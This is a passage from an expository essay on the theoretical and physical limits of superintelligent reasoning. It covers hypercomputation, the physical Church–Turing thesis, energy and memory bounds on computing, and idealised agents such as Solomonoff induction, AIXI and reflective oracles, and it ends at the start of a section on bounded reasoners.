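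That conclusion follows only if superintelligence means a higher class of computing power, and the usual definitions don't require this. A chess program can beat everyone alive without belonging to a higher class than its opponents. Σ₂ is also only an upper bound, and nothing suggests that people can answer every question in it. A reasoner could therefore be far better than people and still be computable.

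The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal in much the same way as Turing's universal machine, because they can in principle understand any explanation that any mind can. On this view, an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can use computers to increase our own.

Turing proved his claim about universal machines, but nobody has proved the claim about people. A clerk with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and beat the world champion while hardly understanding the game. Understanding therefore requires more than the ability to follow any program, and Deutsch attributes the difference to human creativity. That creativity may have no limits, but Turing's result doesn't imply this.

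Universality also leaves out how well a program works. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish the functions a system can compute from the methods it uses to compute them, and mention two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours, needs up to 500 billion comparisons for a million items. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and combines them, needs about 20 million. Both produce the same list, but merge sort may be thousands of times faster on the same computer. Enough extra hardware could make up for the worse method, yet it would be odd to say the two differ only in speed.

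Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes the quality of thought from its speed and from the number of minds working together. He notes that some people of normal intelligence are tone-deaf, which suggests that certain abilities depend on special brain circuits and not just on general processing power. There may be other abilities for which no human has the circuits. Deutsch could reply that we would be able to imitate such a circuit once we knew how it worked. Both could be right, because Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand with as much time and memory as they needed, while a superintelligence of Bostrom's kind might understand the same things within hours.

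### How ideal is an ideal reasoner?

Much of this debate concerns an idealised mind, and Chalmers uses a similar idealisation in his work on conceivability. He asks what would still seem conceivable on ideal reflection, since we may think we can conceive of something only because we have missed a contradiction that a better reasoner would find. But he notes that there may be no ideal reasoner, because for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. He therefore suggests that a conclusion holds on ideal reflection if no better reasoning would overturn it. This criterion fits a reasoner that keeps adding axioms and never reaches a last stage.

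What an ideal reasoner could settle depends greatly on whether "ideal" includes checking infinitely many cases. A mind that took half a minute to test whether 4 is the sum of two primes, a quarter of a minute to test 6, an eighth to test 8, and so on, would have tested every even number above 2 after one minute. Bertrand Russell remarked in the 1930s that going through all the digits of π was "medically impossible" rather than logically impossible. A reasoner with this ability could decide whether any given program halts by watching its entire run. If it could also nest these checks to any finite depth, checking infinitely many cases for each of infinitely many numbers and so on, it could settle every statement of arithmetic.

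Both of Gödel's hopes would then be true of the ideal reasoner, at least for arithmetic, but only because we had built them into the idealisation. Koellner's idealised mind is weaker. It has proofs of any finite length, and Koellner doubts that even this much idealisation is justified. Gödel told Wang that by a mind he meant "an individual mind of unlimited life span". Such a mind could write down arbitrarily long proofs, and if it was willing to revise its opinions, it would eventually hold the right one about whether any given program halts. But it would never finish checking all the numbers.

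## Physical arguments: uncomputable processes and the limits of hardware

Turing's theorem would not limit a mind that could finish checking infinitely many cases, so it matters whether anyone could build one. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle this, because it concerns only what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. A hypercomputer is a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. None exists, but a superintelligence might know enough physics to build one, if physics permits it.

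### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three claims about what physics allows. Each implies the one above it.

| Thesis | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes | A working hypercomputer |
| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy we specify | A natural process that no program can approximate |
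| Super-bold | A program can answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including its whole future | An ordinary computer with unlimited memory, since no program can always tell whether it will halt |

The modest thesis matters most for what a superintelligence could build, because the super-bold thesis could be false without helping anyone compute anything new. For example, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can always tell from the forces between neighbouring atoms whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their model was highly artificial, and a superintelligence might still settle the question for every material it wanted to make.

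The best-known challenge to the bold thesis is a mathematical result from 1981, when Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such a starting state is too contrived to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

Piccinini (2011) defends the modest version in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three versions as open. They wrote in a 2019 article that there was "not a shred of evidence" against the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, but that asserting it would be premature.

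### A machine that halves the time of each step

The simplest design is a computer that speeds up as it runs, like the mind that tests every even number within a minute. Its first step takes half a second, its second takes a quarter of a second, and so on, so one second is enough to show whether a program halts.

Suppose a computer's first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps in one second. Quantum mechanics rules this out for any machine with finite energy. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. It says that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Halving the time of a step therefore doubles the energy it needs. By step 169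 the computer would need more energy than a kilogram of mass contains, and doubling the mass would allow only one more step. Step 144 would already be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, where physicists have no tested theory. The energy requirement follows from ordinary quantum mechanics, so the objection doesn't depend on what happens at that scale.

### An endless computation in a finite wait

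Relativity offers a subtler method, because clocks that take different paths can record different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for ever while its entire history lies in the past of a single moment in an observer's life. Copeland and Shagrir describe how the two would solve the halting problem:

1. The observer writes down "never halts" and sends the program to the computer.
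2. The computer runs the program, and sends a signal back only if it stops.
3. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the answer to "halts".

This is the guess-and-revise program for the halting problem, with the difference that the observer knows when it is too late for another revision.

Einstein's equations have solutions with this property, including Roy Kerr's ideal rotating black hole. István Németi and colleagues proposed leaving the computer on Earth while an observer falls into a very large, slowly rotating black hole. She would reach an inner horizon after a finite time by her own watch, and by then signals sent at any time in the infinite future outside could have reached her. Németi's group thinks she could survive on a carefully chosen path, and that humans might one day "even build" such a computer. She could not send the answer back to Earth, so a superintelligence would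 have to enter the black hole itself to learn it.

The main objection goes back to Penrose, who pointed out that all the light and other radiation falling in would also arrive within that finite time. Its frequency would rise without limit as she neared the inner horizon, and the signal itself might destroy her. Gurriaran (2026), in *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i₊*, proved that in a slightly disturbed black hole the curvature of spacetime blows up at part of this horizon, so spacetime cannot continue smoothly beyond it. The proof assumes the disturbances die away at the rate physicists expect. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk had already shown that spacetime remains continuous there, so the theorem does not prove that she would die. The theorem also relies on Einstein's equations, which nobody has tested inside a black hole.

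The computer may also need unlimited memory to run a program for ever. With a fixed amount, it must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state, and an ordinary computer with enough extra memory could detect either outcome without a black hole. The black hole itself would have to last for ever, which it won't if Stephen Hawking was right that black holes slowly evaporate.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent infinite speed-ups in general. In empty space, an observer who accelerates ages less than a computer that doesn't, but theory predicts that she also feels heat, which is called the Unruh effect. If she can withstand a temperature T and the trip takes time τ by her own clock, the factor α by which the computer gains on her satisfies

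ln α ≤ πTτ

in units where the speed of light, ħ and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several curved spacetimes, partly by relying on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

This limit is finite but extremely high. For a one-second trip at room temperature, it allows a speed-up of about e to the power of 10¹⁴. To reach it, the observer would have to accelerate at about 10²² times Earth's gravity, so other obstacles would presumably stop her first.

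Borsten and Kim exclude observers made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal and experience no time. A software superintelligence might travel this way, or have itself paused while another computer worked. However long the pause, it would end after a finite time, when the other computer had taken only finitely many steps.

### Penrose's uncomputable collapse

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a state that combines several possibilities, such as being in two places, but a measurement yields only one of them. The standard theory gives the probability of each result. Penrose had concluded from his Gödelian argument that human thought is uncomputable, and he needed a physical process to account for this. He proposed that gravity makes combined states collapse into a single possibility without any measurement, that the result is not computable, and that the brain uses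 this process.

One objection to Penrose's theory is that the brain is too warm to sustain the quantum states it requires. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that interactions with their surroundings would destroy these states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas nerve cells take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's collaborators dispute the figures. Even if the figures are right, the objection may apply only to humans, because a superintelligence could use hardware cooled to near absolute zero.

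Gravity could also cause the collapse without making it useful for computation. If the results follow the usual quantum probabilities, they are random, and a program that uses random numbers still cannot solve the halting problem. Penrose needs results that depart from those probabilities in a systematic, uncomputable way. Nobody has found such a departure in an experiment or written down a law for it.

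### Could anyone tell that it worked?

The logician Martin Davis raised a different objection, which is that output alone can't show that a machine of any design is doing something uncomputable. His *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* points out that if a company guaranteed that its machine printed an uncomputable sequence of numbers, customers would only ever see finitely many of them, and any finite list is also the beginning of some computable sequence.

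Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, conclude that tests could expose a false hypercomputer but never confirm a real one. If a device outputs that a program halts, we can in principle check by running the program. But checking that a program runs forever requires a proof, and no formal system has a proof for every such program.

We can sometimes check answers that we could not have found ourselves. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of a device that reports that no relabelling of two networks' points would make them identical. To test this, we secretly choose one of the networks, shuffle its labels, and have the device identify which one it came from. If the networks are the same up to relabelling, the device can do no better than chance, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. Similar methods work for every problem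 in PSPACE, but not for the halting problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a hypercomputer might exist even if nobody could recognise it. Davis (2004) agreed in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, but said that the difficulty of recognising it "certainly counts against its possible usefulness".

It seems reasonable to give some trust to a device that appears to solve the halting problem, even if nobody can test it on every program. Nobody can test a pocket calculator on every sum, and we trust it because we know how it works. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, remarks that even counting the marbles in a jar depends on physical assumptions. If a device had correctly identified the Riemann hypothesis and a thousand other conjectures as true before anyone proved them, a superintelligence would be foolish to ignore it. But the superintelligence could not be sure that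 the device was right about every program, because it would have to trust a physical theory over unlimited time or to unlimited precision, and no experiment can test a theory that far.

### From undecidability to non-algorithmic physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no theory of everything can be purely algorithmic, and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Some true statements are then unprovable in the theory. They suggest that these include physical facts, such as the detailed state of a particular black hole. To cover such facts, they add a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can reproduce.

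Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that such arguments rest on a confusion between what a theory can prove and what a process can do. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No program can always tell whether a starting pattern will eventually settle down, yet any laptop can run the game step by step. Similarly, the universe could follow computable laws from one moment to the next even if some questions about its whole future were undecidable.

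Redden's reply is good. Several of the examples that Faizal and colleagues use, including the spectral gap, count at most against the super-bold thesis, but a simulation requires only the bold one. Faizal and colleagues also give no reason to think that the state of a particular black hole corresponds to an unprovable statement. Redden's only mistake is to add that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". That thesis is about what a human clerk can compute, so it cannot rule out a machine that computes more.

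Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, concludes more cautiously that if space and time are not made of smallest units, physicists will never be able to establish whether they have found the final theory. That would limit what any physicist, even a superintelligent one, can know, but it would not make nature uncomputable.

### Energy, speed and memory

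If hypercomputers are impossible, a superintelligence is limited to ordinary computation, which takes energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy needed to erase a bit as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the erased information ends up in the random motion of molecules as heat. Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed this in 2012 using a tiny glass bead in a laser trap, measuring heat close to the minimum.

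Landauer's principle does not limit the number of steps in a computation. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation with reversible steps, which erase nothing. In practice, a computer also has to correct errors, which takes energy.

In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed that a computer could process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of its mass. Lloyd notes that critics faulted the derivation for misreading the uncertainty principle. The Margolus–Levitin theorem provides a sounder basis and a limit four times as high. Lloyd applied it to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that uses all its mass as energy, and calculated that it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would get less energy and run more slowly.

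The theorem is ordinary quantum mechanics, and Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy involved allows. The extrapolation is the assumption that someone could control a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy. The computer's memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in 10¹⁰ operations, it would have to shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter, which would not have to contain an explosion. It would store one bit on each atomic nucleus, and he estimates its speed at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but nobody knows how to build it either.

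Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, the number of bits a region can hold is at most proportional to its diameter times the energy inside it. For a kilogram in a ball ten centimetres across, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is much lower, at 2 × 10³¹. Bekenstein's bound comes from the theory of black holes, and no experiment has come close to it. If it is right, any machine of finite size and energy has finite memory, and so falls short even of a Turing machine, which has an endless tape.

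Size also affects how a mind could work. In the time light takes to cross the ultimate laptop, each of its bits could flip about 10¹⁰ times. Its parts would therefore perform many operations before signals could pass between them, and it might resemble a large organisation more than a single thinker. Lloyd calculates that compressing the kilogram into a black hole would remove this lag, but the hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't have, to determine whether anyone could read an answer from its radiation.

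### Brute force and better algorithms

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The table shows how many steps various machines could take in that time.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Steps in the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| A large supercomputer of today | 10¹⁸ | 2¹¹⁸ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 2¹⁹¹ |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2²²⁷ |
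| The Moon, turned into ultimate laptops | 4 × 10⁷³ | 2³⁰³ |
| All ordinary matter in the observable universe, likewise | about 10¹⁰⁴ | about 2⁴⁰⁴ |

A brute-force search over 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ candidates. At one candidate per step, the ultimate laptop would need about 10²² times the age of the universe to try them all. A computer with the mass of the Moon, running at the same speed per kilogram, could finish in under two billion years, but a search over 500 bits would be beyond a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe. Running a computer as a controlled thermonuclear explosion instead of as ordinary matter adds only 36 bits to the search it can complete in a given time.

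A better algorithm can help far more. Ignoring constant factors, the best method on record in August 2026 takes about 2¹¹⁶ steps in the worst case to solve a 3-SAT formula with 300 variables, instead of 2³⁰⁰. Today's supercomputer would need a couple of billion years for that, and the kilogram of ordinary matter well under a second. Factoring a 300-bit number by trying one divisor after another can take 2¹⁵⁰ divisions, which is too many for the supercomputer, but a laptop using the quadratic sieve can factor the number within hours.

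Some searches have no structure to exploit, so the only option is to test candidates. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm lets a quantum computer search 2ⁿ candidates in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum program can do substantially better by testing alone. Even a superintelligence that used all the matter in the observable universe for the whole age of the universe could not search the possible values of more than about 800 bits this way.

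## Mathematical models of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation

Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists often ask how a reasoner would think if it had unlimited time, energy and memory. Their models define perfect reasoning precisely, but most of them define answers that no program can compute, even with unlimited resources.

### Logical omniscience

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a logic of knowledge in which a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with what they know. Suppose Ann knows A and knows that A implies B. Both are true in all those worlds, so B is true in them too, and Ann knows B. By the same reasoning, she knows every logical consequence of what she knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real person has it. A logically omniscient person who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic would know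 all its theorems, including those whose proofs are too long to write down.

Gödel's theorem still limits what a logically omniscient reasoner can know. If the reasoner's mathematical knowledge consists of the axioms of Peano arithmetic and their consequences, it doesn't know that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Bayesian reasoners, who assign probabilities to their beliefs and update them on evidence, are logically omniscient in theory, because the usual rules of probability require them to give every logical truth a probability of 1. For example, a perfect Bayesian who accepted the axioms behind Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been certain from the start that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

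Standard decision theory assumes even more. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a perfect Bayesian as an agent that may not know which possible world is the real one, but can deduce exactly what each action would lead to in any given world. For a bet that pays £100 if the program Antihydra ever halts, knowing the payoff in every possible world means knowing whether Antihydra halts. An agent that can do this for all such bets has an oracle for the halting problem.

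No program can meet even the weaker Bayesian requirement. Suppose a program P gave every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1 and every statement the system refutes a probability of 0. We could write a program D, which refers to its own text by a standard trick, as follows:

1. Run P to get the probability of the statement "D prints 1".
2. If it is above one half, print 0. Otherwise print 1.

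D finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it prints, and P would have to be certain of the right answer. But D prints the opposite of P's answer.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the bits observed so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write it as

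M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Coin flips would produce a particular ten-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so M(x) is the probability that a universal machine running a random program prints x first. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

For a small example, suppose there are only four programs, with lengths chosen for illustration, and we observe the bits 0, 1, 0, 1.

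| Output of the program | Length in bits | Weight | Probability after 0 | After 01 | After 010 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000… | 2 | 1/4 | 16/29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101010… | 3 | 1/8 | 8/29 | 8/13 | 8/13 | 8/9 |
| 0100100… | 4 | 1/16 | 4/29 | 4/13 | 4/13 | 0 |
| 0101111… | 6 | 1/64 | 1/29 | 1/13 | 1/13 | 1/9 |

The method discards any program that prints a wrong bit and keeps the relative weights of the rest. After four bits, two programs remain, and the method assigns probability 8/9 to the next bit being 0.

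Including every program limits how many mistakes Solomonoff's method can make. Suppose a program of k bits produces the sequence. This program always matches the data, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᵏ, however long x becomes. M(x) is also no greater than the product of the probabilities the method gave to the bits that occurred. Whenever the method gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, that product at least halves, so this can happen at most k times. On an endless sequence from a million-bit program, the method therefore makes at most a million such mistakes. A similar limit applies to sequences with a random element. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number of the order of √E.

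To compute M(x), we would have to know which programs will eventually print x. We can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but since some programs run forever without printing anything more, we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is.

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this method from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action a at each step and receives a percept e, which includes a reward r. If h is the history so far, AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum in

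V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · (r + V(hae))

where V(h) is the total reward it can expect from then on, and is zero after an agreed last step. The term ξ(e | ha) is the probability that e comes next. It comes from a mixture like Solomonoff's, in which every program q that would have answered the past actions with the past percepts has weight 2^(−|q|). To evaluate the formula, AIXI goes through every possible future to the end, choosing its best action at each of its own moves and averaging over the percepts that might follow.

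The formula makes AIXI explore without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, while lever B either always gives 1, with probability 1/4, or always gives 0. With ten pulls left, pulling only A yields a total of 6. Trying B once, and returning to A if B gives 0, yields ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 9 × 0.6 = 6.55 on average, so AIXI tries B. With fewer than five pulls left, it would stay with A.

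Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more. Another agent may do better in a single environment. For example, if one of two doors leads to endless rewards and the other to none, and nothing indicates which, AIXI may choose the wrong door, while a program that always goes left may happen to be right. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average reward as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

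People can reasonably object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictions, but for an agent the damage can be permanent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with "dogmatic beliefs". Such an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it would never make one and never find out that it was wrong.

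### Which ideals a program can approach

Leike and Hutter worked out how far these ideals are from being computable. Some are limit-computable, meaning a program can approach them by revising its guesses. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an ordinary Turing machine cannot approach anything beyond this level.

| Ideal | How near a program can get |
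|---|---|
| M(x) | A program can approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's predictions, M(x1)/M(x) | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, always taking the very best action | Limit-computable with an oracle for the halting problem |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, within a small margin of the best | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition, within a small margin | Limit-computable with a halting oracle, but for some choices of universal machine not without one |
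| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition, within a small margin | Limit-computable |

Exact optimality is hard because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates of their values will get closer together but never show that they are equal. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

Hutter's original definition caused the trouble with an endless future because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. If one action brings a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another brings a reward of 0.01 and then nothing forever, the original agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts all rewards, which corrects this odd choice and makes the agent limit-computable to within a small margin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues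 that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit-computable. This is a modest standard, since a user can't tell when the program's answer has become reliable.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any computable predictor, we can write a program that always emits the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Take Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating how likely something is from how often it has happened. After n bits, of which m were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 2). If we emit 0 whenever the two bits are equally likely, the sequence begins like this:

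| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Bit emitted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 01010…, yet Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would learn this sequence but would do badly on another. Even if a program can only estimate a predictor's probabilities, the estimates are enough to construct a sequence on which the predictor does little better than guessing.

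Solomonoff's method learns all of these sequences, because a program produces each of them. It fails on the sequence defined to do the opposite of what it predicts, but no program produces that sequence, and the guarantee covers only computable sequences.

Leike and Hutter use a similar argument to prove that AIXI is not computable. If it were, a program could run an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment would have some weight w in AIXI's mixture, and AIXI would learn to predict it and come to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow its policy. But deviating once would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

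### Why powerful predictors are complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no computable method is nearly as simple and nearly as good as Solomonoff's theory, which fits on one line. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and said that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He showed that any computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be at least about n bits long.

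For any predictor of k bits, a program only slightly longer than k bits can output the opposite of each prediction, and the predictor never learns that output. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n therefore can't be much smaller than n bits.

Predictors of about that length exist. One stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs every program of up to n bits until that many have printed enough bits, then follows one that matches the observations. But no program can compute the stored number for every n, so this doesn't give us a way to build such predictors. As with Turing's theorem, an AI that rewrites itself counts as a single program, so rewriting its code would not get it past Legg's bound.

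Legg then showed that incompleteness limits what we can prove about such predictors. Suppose a sound formal system could prove, for some large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could search for the first such proof and then do whatever that predictor does. Its length would be a fixed number of bits plus the roughly log n bits needed to specify n. The program would therefore learn every sequence up to complexity n while being far shorter than n bits, which the first theorem rules out. Legg assumes only that the system is consistent, but the argument also needs it not to prove false claims about predictors. He estimates that such proofs become impossible at an n of around 1,000.

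Legg concludes that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful predictors, and that their development must become mostly experimental. This was a good forecast of how people would build AI, but the theorem supports it only weakly, because the proof relies on sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg also gave an easy proof that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. That predictor is far too slow to use, so for the sequences anyone is likely to meet, the obstacle is computing time rather than incompleteness.

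### A reasoner inside its own world

AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running their mind. A real AI would need to know that it runs on a computer that is part of the world.

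Two AIXI agents are also not guaranteed to predict each other well. Suppose they play Matching Pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second if they differ. Each AIXI considers only computable opponents, and AIXI is not computable, so neither agent's mixture includes its real opponent. Adding the opponent to the mixture would change the agent's best strategy, which the opponent would then have to add to its own mixture, and so on. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the case where players' beliefs include the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

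Wyeth and Hutter examined the most obvious fix, applying Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. They considered about the simplest possible environment, which repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the next percept being a copy never becomes reliably high. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one. The usual rescaling, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, removes the problem in deterministic environments, but perhaps not in random ones.

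### Reflective oracles

A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another machine that has the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore defined a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may consult the oracle itself. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?" If M always finishes with 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

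A machine M can query an oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is less than one half, M probably returns 1, so the oracle should always answer yes and q should be 1.
- If q is more than one half, M probably returns 0, so the oracle should always answer no and q should be 0.
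- If q is exactly one half, M returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random, and everything is consistent.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can be consistent in this way about all machines at once. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem like those economists use to show that games have equilibria. Agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their actions also play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

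The random answers block the diagonal argument only because no program can compute their probabilities. If one could, M could calculate q instead of querying the oracle. It would refine its estimate until it established either that q was below 3/4, and return 1, or that q was above 1/4, and return 0. Returning 1 would require q to be 1, and returning 0 would require q to be 0, so either result would contradict the bound M had just established. But Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

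Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used this oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. In a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the rules, the proof requires them to explore more, by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

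Meulemans and colleagues go further by having the agent predict its own actions and percepts as parts of one universe. They replace the reflective oracle with one that answers questions about a Solomonoff-like mixture of machines that can consult that same oracle, and prove that it exists. The new oracle has the advantage of leaving out machines that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle can assign them arbitrary outputs. But all agents must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

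An agent that predicts itself may also behave differently. Suppose two copies of it must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, and more computing power would not settle the question.

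Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, partly because programs can approximate it. But they consider its unlimited computation a serious weakness, because it is unclear how an agent with no need for faster algorithms would treat improvements to itself.

### How tight the upper bound is

The limits on programs don't apply to these ideals, but only because the ideals are not programs. They therefore set an upper limit on real reasoners. No superintelligence can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's average, and one made of software can only approach that score. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms come closer with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

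The diagonal argument guarantees that any program falls short of AIXI, but the shortfall it guarantees is small. If the program is k bits long, the environment built to defeat it takes slightly more than k bits to describe, so its weight in the average is roughly 2⁻ᵏ. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A superintelligence could therefore fail completely in that environment with almost no effect on its average score.

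Lack of time would presumably limit it far more. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, AIXI's formula covers 2²⁰⁰ futures for a plan of only 100 steps. That is more than the number of operations a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform in the age of the universe, at Lloyd's estimated speed, and it doesn't include the work of running the programs in the mixture.

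## Models of reasoners with limited time and memory

AIXI's definition ignores the time and memory that computation takes, so it is a poor guide to how a reasoner on real hardware should think. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to define good reasoning with these limits included from the start. Some of their definitions cover how a reasoner should act when it can't think for long, and others cover what it should believe about a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor refuted.

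### Counting the cost of thought

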